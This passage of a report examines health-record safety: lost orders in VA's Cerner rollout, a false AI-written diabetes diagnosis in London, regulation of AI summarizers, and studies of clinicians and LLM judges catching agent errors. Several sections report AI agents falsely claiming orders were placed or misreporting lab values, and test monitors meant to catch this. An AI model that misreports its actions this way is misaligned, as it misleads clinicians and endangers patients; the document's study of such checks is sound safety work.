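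Remy also wrote that orders mostly go unfilled because of human error, such as data entry mistakes. The inspectors rejected this because the EHR had offered the invalid locations and then accepted the orders. Oracle's Mike Sicilia was more candid with senators six weeks after Oracle bought Cerner. In Sicilia (2022), *Statement of Mike Sicilia, Executive Vice President Industries*, he said that the queue "was not a bug" and that the orders were not lost, because the EHR had set them aside for manual review. But he conceded that far too many orders went there, that the review was late, and that Cerner had designed the queue to account for human error rather than reduce it.

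VA OIG agreed that the queue worked as designed, but it blamed that design for the lost orders. An investigator who looked only for a malfunction would have missed the cause.

Cerner removed the unmapped locations from the list in September 2021, almost 11 months after the first ticket. It added an alert for doctors in February 2022, and VHA staff could see the queue from March. On June 23, 2022, the head of the modernization office told the inspectors that the work was complete and that the queue held 28 orders on average, but the inspectors had found 522 orders in it that morning, across six medical centers.

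The figures conflict less than they seem to, because Remy's written response gives 28 as the average for Spokane alone. Remy also said that five of the orders that day were at Spokane. If that is right, nearly all of the 522 orders were at hospitals that adopted the EHR after VA had learned about the queue. Oracle delivered another fix on August 1, but Elnahal would not say that it had fully solved the problem, according to Federal News Network's *VA ‘not confident’ EHR issues preventing future rollouts are resolved*.

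Congress learned of the harm late. Remy's briefing material for a House hearing in November 2021 listed patients whom the new EHR had harmed, but Remy did not mention them when testifying. The head of the modernization office received details of the harm from VHA staff, but about four months later, in April 2022, told Congress that there was no evidence of harm.

At a Senate hearing on September 21, 2022, the chairman introduced Remy as the "accountable official" for the project (Senate Appropriations Committee's *VA's Electronic Health Record Modernization* (2023)). Remy said that VA was holding Cerner and itself accountable. VA OIG had recommended that Remy review why Cerner had not informed VA and take action. A week after the hearing, VA OIG closed that recommendation as "Not Implemented". In February 2023, it closed its other recommendation, to evaluate the queue and the fixes, as implemented.

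All this came out because VA is a public body overseen by an inspector general and congressional committees. If every Cerner client has an unknown queue, private hospitals may have lost orders too, but nobody has a comparable duty to look for them and publish the results.

### What the contract made Cerner pay for

VA's 2018 contract with Cerner did little to penalize poor performance. By mid-2022, Cerner had received $4.4 billion and paid back roughly $325,000 in penalties, or 0.007%, although the EHR had gone down more than 500 times (*VA Signs New, Tougher Contract with Company Handling Faulty Electronic Health Records* (2023)). In May 2023, VA negotiated new terms with 28 performance measures and larger credits for missed targets. A VA official said the new terms would have brought in about 30 times as much for the outages. That would be nearly $10 million, still about 0.2% of the $4.4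 billion.

Measuring outages also misses lost orders, because the EHR was running normally when it misdirected them. Bloomberg Government's *Oracle’s $5 Billion Health IT Contract Adds Penalties, Oversight* reports that outages were the only one of the 28 measures that VA specified in its announcement, and The Spokesman-Review's *VA, Oracle Cerner agree on modified contract for troubled computer system* reports that VA declined to give details of the measures. One of the others may cover the delivery of orders, but the public can't tell. To hold a vendor accountable for lost orders, a buyer would need a contract that measures them, for example by the share of signed orders that reach the right service within a day.

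In 2022, Sicilia promised that Oracle would fix problems with performance or workflow at its own expense. In August 2026, VA raised the contract's ceiling from $10 billion to $27 billion, citing unexpected complexity and extensive customization for individual sites in its contracting documents (Will (2026), *Inside the bipartisan backlash to the $27 billion VA-Oracle EHRM contract*). Members of both parties on the House Veterans' Affairs Committee voted to subpoena Oracle. Sicilia, by then a chief executive of the company, testified in November and attributed the increase to the project's expanded scope (Hughes (2026), *Lawmakers press Oracle CEO on ballooning VA EHR modernization costs*).

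After a three-year pause, VA installed the EHR at 13 medical centers in 2026 and plans 26 more in 2027. VA has yet to fully implement 11 of the 18 recommendations made by GAO, Congress's audit office, according to the office's testimony *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*. VA officials told the auditors that four new sites in Michigan are generally meeting their performance targets. But the association of VA physicians and dentists has asked for a pause, independent patient safety reviews and repairs at existing sites (Graham (2026), in *VA physicians’ and dentists’ association urges pause in new health record system*).

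### Checking that an order arrived

In Spokane, the doctor's screen and the patient's chart both showed a signed order, and only the clinic's schedule showed that something was wrong. Suppose a hospital uses a second program to confirm each of an agent's orders by reading it back from the record through FHIR. The program would catch a false completion, because it would find no order. But it would have approved all 11,043 orders in Spokane, because it would check only that each order was in the EHR, not that it had been delivered.

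A hospital could instead compare the orders that clinicians have signed with the orders that each service has received or scheduled, every day. Someone would have to be responsible for resolving any differences by a deadline that suits the order. A psychiatric visit due in four weeks should have a date within days, and an urgent scan within hours. This takes staff time. Staff in Spokane spent an estimated 165 hours over six months monitoring and clearing the hospital's queue, after Cerner had removed the unmapped locations.

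If an agent reports placing an order that it never placed, even this comparison would not catch the error, because the order would be missing from both lists. To detect it, the hospital would have to log the doctor's request to the agent separately from the agent's account of what it did, and start the comparison from that request.

The unknown queue was in some ways easy to deal with once VA knew about it. The same kind of order to the same location failed every time, whoever signed it, so Cerner could remove the bad locations from the list. The queue also kept the orders, so reviewers could work through them. A wrong location code in an agent's instructions would behave much the same way. But an agent can also place an order correctly many times and then, on one occasion, report placing an order that it didn't place. Nothing keeps the missing order for someone to find later, and the same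 request may succeed when an investigator repeats it.

Scattered errors are also harder to notice. In Spokane, so many radiology orders vanished at once that within four days patients were asking one department about them. If an agent lost one order in several hundred across all of a hospital's clinics, each complaint would look like an ordinary scheduling mistake.

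## A false diabetes diagnosis in London, and tests of whether clinicians catch AI errors

In 2025, a healthy man in his mid-20s in London received a letter inviting him to a diabetic eye screening, a yearly check for people with diabetes. He didn't have diabetes. He briefly worried that someone had diagnosed him without telling him, then assumed the letter was an administrative mistake. Nolan (2025) reports in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* that the source was an AI-written summary in his record at his general practice (GP), the British equivalent of a family doctor's office.

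He already had a routine blood test booked for the next day. The nurse questioned the diagnosis, and when the patient said he wasn't diabetic, they looked through the record together. The patient then requested the full record and found the entry that had added the diabetes diagnosis, labeled "generated by Annie AI". Annie is a tool from Anima Health, whose software summarizes incoming letters for GP practices and suggests the codes staff use to file diagnoses.

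The entry appeared around the time he went to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but it didn't mention tonsillitis. It falsely recorded chest pain and shortness of breath from "likely angina due to coronary artery disease", as well as Type 2 diabetes and drugs with their doses. The letter gave its source as "Health Hospital", at "456 Care Road" in "Health City", which was also false.

The address looks more like sample text than a misreading of a real letter. The tool may have failed to read the tonsillitis letter and produced a typical-looking one instead, but the cause isn't publicly known because Anima did not answer Nolan's questions.

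The patient found the error partly by luck. A diabetes diagnosis leads to a screening invitation, but a false diagnosis of angina alone might not have produced any letter. He was also young, well and sure he didn't have the disease. An NHS employee told Nolan that many elderly or less literate patients might never know anything was wrong.

A false diagnosis can also do damage for longer than a wrong order, such as the potassium overdose in the earlier example, because the diagnosis stays in the record and later readers treat it as part of the patient's history. In the London case, the next step was only an eye test. A doctor in an emergency department, or an agent that renews prescriptions from the drug list, could have done something more dangerous based on the same entry.

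### A one-off, or bound to happen

Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the NHS, called the event a "one-off case of human error". By his account, a medical summariser, an employee who condenses letters into the record, spotted the mistake and began to correct the draft, but got distracted and saved the original version. Noble stressed that Anima only suggests codes and a summary, and that a human must review every document before anyone files it or acts on it.

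If that account is right, the reviewer failed at the easy part of the task after doing the hard part. The practice had a rule that should have stopped the error, and one of its own staff let the error through, so it is reasonable for the practice to accept blame.

The NHS employee who spoke to Nolan disagreed, calling such mistakes "fairly inevitable" when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a practice processes 1,000 letters a month, 1% of the drafts contain a serious invention, and staff let 5% of those through:

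1,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.5 false entries per month

Each practice would have a false entry about every two months, and each would look like a one-off to the person who saved it. A company with 100 such practices would have about 50 false entries a month across them.

Both explanations can be true, but they call for different fixes. The practice would remind staff to concentrate if the summariser's slip was the cause, but if the slip was predictable, Anima should make serious fabrications rarer and make it harder to save a draft that someone has already started to correct. Checking the sender's address against a list of real hospitals would probably have stopped this draft before anyone read it. Noble's account doesn't explain why the tool wrote the text, and if an investigation stopped at the summariser, other practices would remain exposed to the same fault.

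The label on the entry helped the patient trace it straight to the tool. But the label alone couldn't show that an employee had corrected the text and then saved the wrong version. An investigator could establish that from the record only if it included both versions, the name of the person who saved the entry and the time of each step.

### A low-risk device, or no device at all

Annie's legal status also depended on the assumption that someone would check its work. Nolan reports that the tool was in class I on the register of the UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). UK law sorts general medical devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Manufacturers declare class I themselves, as MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* notes of one AI product, but an outside body has to certify devices in class IIa and above.

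Anima's page about its class I status describes a triage system, which asks patients about their symptoms and advises them where to seek care. This is a different task from summarizing hospital letters. The company also says it is pursuing class II as its product range grows.

Brendan Delaney, a GP and professor of medical informatics at Imperial College London, told Nolan that software gains a medical purpose when it manipulates the original text instead of only recording it. He said most tools in common use were in class I, and at least one company was "scrambling" to start on class IIa because "they ought to have that". Under UK rules, a tool may belong in class IIa if clinicians rely on its output to decide on care. Vendors can reply that clinicians rely on their own review and use the output only as a draft. Settling the dispute therefore depends partly on how thoroughly clinicians check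 the output.

In April 2025, NHS England, which runs the health service in England, sided with those who wanted more regulation. Its guidance on ambient voice technology (tools that listen to a consultation and write the notes) required any tool that summarized to be at least a class I medical device, according to PharmiWeb. Some vendors went further, including TORTUS, whose voice tool gained class IIa certification on June 24, 2026, according to the company's *first AVT certified UKCA Class IIa* (2026). TORTUS argues that composing text is part of a clinician's thinking, and that such software does it on the clinician's behalf.

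Five weeks later, the regulator set a lower bar. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) places many summarizing tools outside device law altogether:

| What the voice tool does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Summarizes a consultation for a clinician to review | No |
| Suggests codes for conditions that someone named aloud, for a clinician to review | No |
| Drafts a letter or discharge summary, partly from the record, for a clinician to edit | No |
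| Suggests diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
| Saves its notes and orders tests without a clinician's review | Yes |

The last row describes an agent in this report's sense, though the MHRA doesn't say which class it would fall into. The guidance covers voice tools, so it applies to a letter summarizer like Annie only by analogy. By that analogy, software that condenses a letter for a clinician to check would probably not be a device. An invented diagnosis wouldn't change this, because the MHRA goes by the manufacturer's intended purpose and holds that hallucinated output doesn't in itself create a new one. It still expects manufacturers to reduce the risk of hallucination through design before relying on warnings.

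The Royal College of Physicians objected in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*. It argues that these tools judge which information is important enough to include, and that two similar products could face different rules because their makers market them differently. It also expects responsibility for errors to fall "more heavily on individual clinicians and trusts". A letter that NHS England and the MHRA sent to hospitals on the day of the guidance supports this expectation. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) says users remain responsible for reviewing and approving anything the tool generates before they rely on it for care.

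The practical loss may be smaller than the college fears, because few people were using the device system to report problems. The trade journal HSJ found that the MHRA had received only five reports about voice tools in 12 months, according to Patient Safety Learning. They concerned incorrect information, patient consent and errors in saving files. On August 6, 2026, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), the successor to HSIB, opened an investigation into voice tools in hospitals. Its report is expected in summer 2027 and will also cover who is accountable for the tools' safety, according to *AVT* (2026) by the law firm Mills & Reeve.

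### The safety file behind the software

Besides device law, England has two clinical safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organizations that use it. They can apply even when a product isn't a medical device. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, a manufacturer must assess how its product could harm patients, document how it controls those risks and appoint a clinical safety officer. A hospital or GP practice must then manage the risks of using the product in its own setting.

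Anima's *Trust Centre* lists DCB0129 among the standards the company follows, with a hazard log for its document product. A hazard log records the ways a product could cause harm and what prevents each one. For a summarizing tool, an obvious hazard is a false diagnosis, and an obvious safeguard is having a person review the draft. The user's own safety assessment may rely on the same safeguard. If so, both assessments could depend on human review without anyone having measured how well the reviewer performs.

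Small organizations may also struggle to make that assessment. HSSIB's *NHS hospitals shouldering digital prescribing safety risks* found that many hospital trusts lacked the resources, skills or support to assess the risks of electronic prescribing software, and a GP practice usually has fewer specialists than a trust.

The legal force of the standards is changing slowly. The current versions date from 2018, and organizations need only "have regard to" them. A change in the law on July 7, 2025 allowed for standards with which organizations "must comply", and another on February 5, 2026 extended the duty to IT suppliers. These changes will matter only once NHS England revises the standards. NHS England concedes that the current versions don't adequately address AI, and its focus groups found that checks on compliance were too weak. A consultation on the revision closed on September 11, 2026,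 according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*.

### How often reviewers catch the error

All of these rules rely on a reviewer noticing most of the errors in an AI draft. The main reason to doubt that reviewers will is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among clinicians who used decision support.

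The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

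Experience therefore helped, but more than half of the experts' ratings were still wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The researchers used a fictitious AI and made 30% of its later suggestions wrong, so the percentages don't carry over to a real product. But they do show that people who can do a task well alone may do it badly when shown a wrong answer.

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment closer to office work. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors from 13 sites around Baltimore and Washington handled 18 simulated messages from patients. Each message came with an AI-drafted reply that the doctor could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions.

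On average, the doctors failed to fix two-thirds of the four faulty drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each one, and only one doctor corrected all four. Yet 90% rated the drafts trustworthy and 75% rated them safe. Doctors may take less care in a simulation, where no patient will read the reply, and no group wrote replies from scratch for comparison. Still, the doctors missed these errors even though they could edit the drafts and their only task was to deal with the messages.

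*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in hospital pilots seldom used AI drafts and nearly always needed to edit the ones they used. But a doctor can rewrite the tone of a message and leave a wrong fact in place, so the number of edits is a poor measure of errors caught.

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, preprint, October 2026) reports a randomized trial in a pediatric emergency department. The trial assigned 153 children to discharge documents that either staff assembled from templates or an AI model drafted for a doctor to review. The researchers analyzed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts. Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts.

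The model had added 22 claims that nothing in the chart supported, and the doctors removed 18 of them (82%). It had also expanded 22 abbreviations incorrectly, and the doctors caught only six (27%). Wrong expansions may be harder to notice because they are usually real medical terms in plausible places, whereas an unsupported claim can surprise a doctor who has just seen the child. "MS", for example, can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate.

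The researchers rated none of the remaining discrepancies in the doctors' final records as serious. That is reassuring, but even with no serious errors in 58 documents, the true rate could still be as high as about 5% by the usual statistical standard. The trial also took place at only one hospital and didn't follow the children's health after discharge.

The pattern fits the invented potassium orders, in which 200 mEq looks wrong but 20 mEq for the wrong patient looks normal. It also makes the London case more worrying. "Health Hospital" in "Health City" was about as obvious as an AI error can be, and the summariser noticed it. If the same false diabetes diagnosis had come with the name of a real London hospital, the summariser would have had much less reason to stop.

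### Checking sixty facts per summary

Human review can still greatly improve AI text. The paper *For the record*, itself a review, cites research on speech-recognition notes in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions are particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

Doctors also put invented information in records. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* reports on a study of 100 hospital stays in which doctors' summaries were just as likely as AI summaries to contain hallucination-type errors. The AI summaries had more omissions and other inaccuracies, though reviewers saw no difference in overall quality. A hospital that rejects AI drafts will therefore still have errors, but in a different mix. Doctors who write their own summaries, however, have had to think through the case and can usually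 explain later where a statement came from.

Doctors may do less of the thinking when an AI writes the first draft. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot of an AI tool in Epic's EHR with 100 general medicine admissions in New York. Residents edited a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of the physician-written ones, but senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI-written ones. Edit rates alone would have made the AI's drafts look better than the physicians'.

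A preprint from Mount Sinai in August 2026 gives an idea of how much there is to check. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarizes the study, which examined 706 summaries by another Epic tool across seven hospitals. The researchers built an automatic detector that split each summary into single facts and looked for support in the chart. In 671 summaries, it examined 40,452 facts and flagged 11.79% as hallucinations:

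40,452 ÷ 671 ≈ 60 facts per summary

60 × 0.1179 ≈ 7 flagged facts per summary

The detector is itself an AI system, and the team validated it on only five summaries, where it agreed with physicians on 96.95% of the facts. Even if every disagreement had been a false alarm, and the detector did equally well elsewhere, the rate would still be nearly 9%, or about five facts per summary. ECU Health reported no hallucinations from its own Epic agent. That is a different product, but the method of checking also affects the count, because a hospital that waits for nurses to complain may find none where a fact-by-fact search would find several.

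On average, the tool drew on only 5.8% of a patient's available notes. Hospital notes repeat information, so it didn't necessarily miss 94% of what mattered. But to find out what it had missed, a reviewer would have to open the notes it hadn't used, so the summary would save little time.

In a survey for the same study, 45.9% of clinicians felt comfortable relying on the output with little verification. That share is worrying given the number of flagged facts, although Yesil Science treats it as a sign of skepticism because it is less than half.

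When the study's researchers generated summaries a second time, only 37.9% had the same meaning as the first version. To know what a doctor read before making a decision, a hospital must therefore keep the version the doctor saw.

### Better ways to review

Hospitals' current review practices have produced poor results, but a better design might improve them. The simplest improvement is to show the source of each statement, so that a reviewer can click on "Type 2 diabetes" and see the sentence in the letter that supports it. NYU Langone did this after its pilot, linking every fact to its source note.

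Doctors at Stanford tried an AI tool with such citations for ten weeks. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, 11 hospital doctors received draft summaries from a system that also cross-checked its own work. The drafts arrived by email overnight, and the doctors could use, edit or ignore them, epocrates reports. The researchers concluded that the safety risk was minimal and that the tool may reduce burnout.

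That conclusion is encouraging, but the safety results came from the doctors' own reports, which leave out any errors they overlooked. The pilot also had no comparison group using the tool without citations, so it can't show how much the links contributed. Links do little to reveal omissions, because a missing fact has no link. In the London case, a link would have exposed the mismatch with the tonsillitis letter, but the summariser had already noticed the mistake, and a link wouldn't have stopped anyone from saving the wrong file.

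Another proposal is to plant known errors among the drafts, as airport scanners insert images of fake weapons to keep staff alert. This would also measure how many errors reviewers miss. Suppose a reviewer catches 15 of 20 planted errors and 30 real ones. If the real errors are equally hard to spot, the reviewer caught about 75% of them too, so there were about 40 and about ten got through. The Leapfrog test applies the same idea to software.

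The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, including wrong abbreviations and omissions, or the estimate would be too favorable. The hospital would also need a reliable way to remove a planted error, such as a false diagnosis, even if the reviewer approved it. The London case began when someone saved a version that should have been discarded. Evidence that planted errors improve the review of AI drafts in clinics is still lacking.

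The same is true of smaller review loads, though the reasoning behind them is sound. A person with four summaries to check can open the sources, but probably couldn't with 40. But vendors sell these tools to save time. Anima's *Process and action documents in half the time* puts manual processing at ten minutes or more per document and promises to cut that by more than half. Some of the saving comes from clerical steps such as matching the letter to the patient, but any time saved on reading shortens the check itself.

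Doctors who carefully review AI drafts may save little time. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* describes a small trial at Kyoto University Hospital in which 17 eye doctors wrote discharge summaries and referral letters for six simulated patients, either by editing AI drafts or from scratch. Editing saved about a minute per discharge summary, but the uncertainty range for that estimate ran from two and a half minutes saved to half a minute lost. Referral letters took longer with the AI.

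Reviewers can also remove useful information. JUCM reports on a Korean study in which six emergency doctors worked on notes for 50 cases. On a five-point scale, AI drafts that doctors had edited scored higher for correctness than manually written notes (4.38 against 4.20). But the edited drafts scored lower for completeness than the unedited ones (4.23 against 4.34), probably because some of the edits cut useful information.

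A fair test of a review process would therefore count the errors that reviewers remove, the errors they leave and the correct facts they delete. Manufacturers are in the best position to run this test before they sell a tool, since they control the screen where reviewers work. HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission recommendations on safe adoption of AI* welcomes a proposal that the MHRA advise manufacturers, during design and testing, on human factors, meaning how people work with a product. That advice would cover AI devices, but tools that only draft for a clinician, which depend on review the most, may now fall outside it. The revised DCB0129 would therefore have to require the same test for those tools.

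## Tests of automatic checks on agents that place orders

Since clinicians miss many errors in AI drafts, a hospital may also want software to check an agent's work. A program with fixed rules can recalculate a dose. A language model can act as an LLM judge, reviewing what the agent did and deciding whether it was correct and safe. How good these checks need to be depends on how often agents make mistakes.

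### How often agents err

Agents have improved quickly on short tasks. When Jiang and colleagues published MedAgentBench in early 2025, the best of 12 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 69.67% of its 300 tasks. It completed 85.33% of the tasks that only involved looking something up but 54% of those that involved changing the record. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) reports that a later team reached 91% with GPT-4.1 after giving the agent better instructions, worked examples and a memory. *Cura 1T* (2026) reports the newest scores, which are 94.0% for a health care model of that name and 93.7% for the strongest general model in the comparison. A version of Cura trained specifically for this test reached 97.3%.

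These scores are little guide to how an agent reacts when the EHR rejects an order, because the original test never sends orders to the record server. It checks that the message is readable, returns a success notice to the agent, and grades the message afterwards. Cura's developers used a running server and found that, before further training, their model often chose the right action but sent a message that the server rejected because a field was missing or a code was wrong. A rejected order does little harm if the agent tells the doctor about it, but if the agent reports success anyway, the result is a false completion.

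Longer tasks are much harder. The 100 tasks in *PhysicianBench* are based on real questions from primary care doctors to specialists and take an average of 27 requests to the EHR and other tools. The best model, GPT-5.5, completed 46.3% of them in a single attempt. It completed about 57% at least once in three attempts but only 28% in all three, so the outcome changed between attempts on roughly three tasks in ten.

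The team divided each task into checkpoints and sorted the failed ones into four categories:

| Category | What went wrong | Average share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning | The agent misinterpreted the data or left out part of the decision | 50.4% |
| Action execution | The agent's order was wrong or missing | 18.8% |
| Documentation | The agent's note lacked something it needed | 18.4% |
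| Data retrieval | The agent didn't find or use the relevant data | 12.4% |

One run by Claude Opus 4.6 contained all four. The patient was a 69-year-old woman whose adrenal glands made too little cortisol because the pituitary gland wasn't signaling them properly. She had written that she was tired and her blood pressure was unstable. The agent retrieved her diagnoses, drugs and test results, saw a high level of the hormone renin, and wrongly concluded that the adrenal glands themselves were diseased. It recommended fludrocortisone, a drug that her condition doesn't call for and that can raise blood pressure and lower potassium. Its plan also included an urgent cardiology referral, but the agent never created one. The run passed two of six checkpoints.

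The missing referral is an example of what the team calls an "output gap", in which the agent writes the correct action in its note but never places the order. This was the most common execution failure in both models that the team examined closely. A colleague who read the note would probably assume that the referral had been ordered.

*PhysicianBench* has since added a 13th agent, which did not raise the top score. Its published results don't include models from late 2026, which would probably do better. *HealthAgentBench* (2026), a separate set of 75 tasks, found steady improvement across model generations up to GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5, but even these were far from solving the benchmark.

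Agents that operate screens also do better on single steps than on whole tasks. Bedi, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *HealthAdminBench*, gave agents 135 administrative tasks, such as obtaining an insurer's approval, in a simulated EHR, two insurers' websites and a fax system. GPT-5.4 completed 82.8% of the steps but only 26.7% of the tasks. A task has about 12.6 steps on average, and if the steps failed independently, the agent would have finished even fewer:

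0.828^12.6 ≈ 0.09, or 9% of tasks

Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent on whole tasks, completed 36.3% of them. Agents often failed to retain details from the EHR long enough to use them on an insurer's website, and some skipped downloading and uploading files altogether.

Steel.dev, which collects benchmark scores, lists 51.9% for two newer Anthropic models. Anthropic ran that test in its own setup, with guides to each website, so the score isn't comparable with the earlier ones. Setup can greatly affect scores. Opus 4.6 scored 14.8% working from screenshots in the researchers' standard software, and 51.9% when given a structured list of the buttons and fields on each page. A hospital that buys a model with a good score could therefore get much worse results in its own setup.

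Figures from working clinics are rare. In *GraphFlow* (2026), workflow software ran once for each of 8,728 patients at three clinics, and 97.08% of the runs completed the step that creates an order in the EHR. The other 255 stopped with an error. The completion rate doesn't show how many of the 8,473 completed orders were correct, which a check would have to establish.

### Planting errors in correct runs

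Testing a checker requires knowing which runs contain errors, so Ghafouri started with correct runs and added errors to them. Two open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, attempted MedAgentBench's 300 tasks and 15 additional potassium and magnesium tasks. Each model did every task twice, which gave 1,260 runs. Ghafouri kept runs that passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter rule-based checker, and wrote scripted runs where the agents had produced no suitable ones.

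The result was 193 correct runs. Ghafouri then made 416 copies with one error in each. The errors were of eight types: acting on the wrong patient, ordering a dose ten times too high or too low, using the wrong unit, ignoring a laboratory result, skipping a required laboratory check, misreporting a value, using the wrong code and falsely reporting completion. Another 60 copies contained only harmless changes, such as fields in a different order.

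Six open-weight LLM judges read the runs one at a time. The main measure of their performance, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which a judge flags only the faulty run, minus the share in which it flags only the correct twin.

Suppose a judge reads 20 pairs. It flags only the faulty run in 12 of them, only the correct run in two, both runs in four and neither in two:

(12 − 2) ÷ 20 = 0.5

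This judge flagged 16 of the 20 faulty runs, so its maker could advertise that it catches 80% of errors, but it also flagged six of the 20 correct runs. A judge that flagged every run would catch all the errors but score zero, because it would also flag every correct run.

### What a judge needs to see

The judges' scores depended mainly on how much of the run they could read. The table shows the results for judges instructed to check each step for errors, and separates errors that changed the agent's final answer from those that did not.

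| What the judge saw | Discrimination, answer unchanged | Discrimination, answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task and the final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's requests to the EHR | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the EHR's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Judges that saw only the final answer were guessing. When the instructions asked for an overall verdict instead, they flagged 56% of correct runs and still couldn't tell them from faulty ones. In the potassium example, a judge can't detect a wrong dose from the answer "I have ordered potassium replacement", which reads the same whether the order was for 20 mEq or 200. The agent's requests show that it ordered 200 mEq, and the EHR's response shows the potassium level of 3.3, from which the judge can work out the correct dose.

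With those instructions to give an overall verdict, the same uninformed judges missed only 11% of the 12 errors with the highest potential for harm. In all 12, the final answer was identical to the one in the correct run, so the judges could not have seen the error. They flagged most of these runs for other reasons and would have been just as likely to flag the correct versions. A hospital told that a product catches 89% of the most dangerous errors should therefore ask how many correct orders it flags.

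Showing judges the agent's reasoning didn't help overall, and it made misreported values harder to catch, lowering discrimination on them by 0.18, possibly because the reasoning repeats the wrong value and makes it seem better supported. Ghafouri also reviewed 40 explanations from judges that had called a run safe, and nine of them mentioned that the reported value contradicted the record.

Medical training didn't guarantee a better judge either. MedGemma, a medical version of the general model Gemma 3, failed to flag four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges flagged all nine. Combining all six judges raised discrimination only to 0.85, from 0.81 for the best single judge, because they tended to miss the same errors. The checks at UCSF had a similar weakness, since each person relied on the person before them.

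### Adding fixed rules

Ghafouri's rule-based checker uses no language model. It checks, among other things, whether the agent acted on the right patient, read the required result before ordering, calculated the dose correctly and sent every order it claimed to have placed. The next table compares the checker with the benchmark's grader and with a majority vote of the judges. For this comparison, the judges were given the complete run.

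| Planted error | Faulty runs | Caught by grader | Caught by rules | Caught by most judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Laboratory check skipped | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
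| False completion | 60 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The grader did best overall, but it has an answer key, which no hospital has for a live patient. It also passed all 38 runs in which the agent placed the right order without checking the laboratory result that justified it. An agent that orders 20 mEq of potassium without reading the level may be right for one patient and wrong for the next, and a grader that checks only the order can't distinguish a lucky guess from an order based on the result.

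This also happened in unmodified runs. Among the 587 that the grader accepted, the rules flagged nine in which the agent was right to place no order but had never retrieved the result it needed to make that decision. Scale Labs found a larger effect in CliniCARE-Bench, in which agents investigate cases in patient records. The best of 16 systems gave the right answer 76.1% of the time, but accuracy fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points when the investigation behind the answer also had to be sound.

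Rules and judges worked well together because they made different mistakes. The rules had no test for a wrong code, but the judges caught every one. The judges sometimes missed an omitted action, which a program can easily detect by comparing two lists. Together, the two methods caught 97% of the planted errors without an answer key, counting a run as caught if either method flagged it. The remaining 3%, about 12 runs, must all have been misreported values, because for every other type of error, one of the two methods caught every case.

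False completion was among the easier errors for the rules to catch. The checker compared the orders the agent said it had placed with the orders it had sent, and caught all 60 cases. The average judge caught 80%. The error also arose on its own in the 1,260 original runs, where actions that the agent reported but never submitted were among the most common problems the rules found. At least one rule fired in 25% of those runs.

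The 97% is probably too high for a real hospital. Ghafouri designed both the errors and the rules, and several rules match an error type almost exactly. Each faulty run contained a single error, in a task of at most eight rounds. Of the 34 correct runs with a drug order, 32 were scripted, and real agents' runs may be messier. The server never saved an order, so the study tested the checks only on proposed orders and couldn't show whether they would detect an order that went wrong after the EHR accepted it.

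The judges were open-weight models with at most 120 billion parameters, so a stronger commercial model might do better. The failure of judges that saw only the final answer is the finding least likely to depend on the choice of model, because no model can find an error in text that contains no trace of it.

### When most warnings are false

A checker also has to leave correct orders alone. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of an agent's runs contained an error, only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be real. Take 10,000 runs, of which 100 are faulty, and a judge that catches 85 of them:

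85 real warnings ÷ 0.25 = 340 warnings in total

340 − 85 = 255 false alarms

If 5% of runs were faulty, 63% of warnings would be real. With a more reliable agent, a larger share of the same judge's warnings would be false, because fewer orders would contain errors.

A rate of one real warning in four is still better than that of the drug alerts at the medical center that withdrew its alert system, where only about one in 12 was worth reading. But a hospital's staff would get the judge's warnings on top of its existing drug alerts, unless it removed some of those.

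The combined check would produce more false alarms than the judges alone, but the study provides no way to tell how many more. Ghafouri used the rule-based checker to choose the correct runs, so the checker could not have flagged any of them. Before using the rules to interrupt anyone, a hospital would have to measure how often they raise false alarms on its own orders.

### Checks that stop an action

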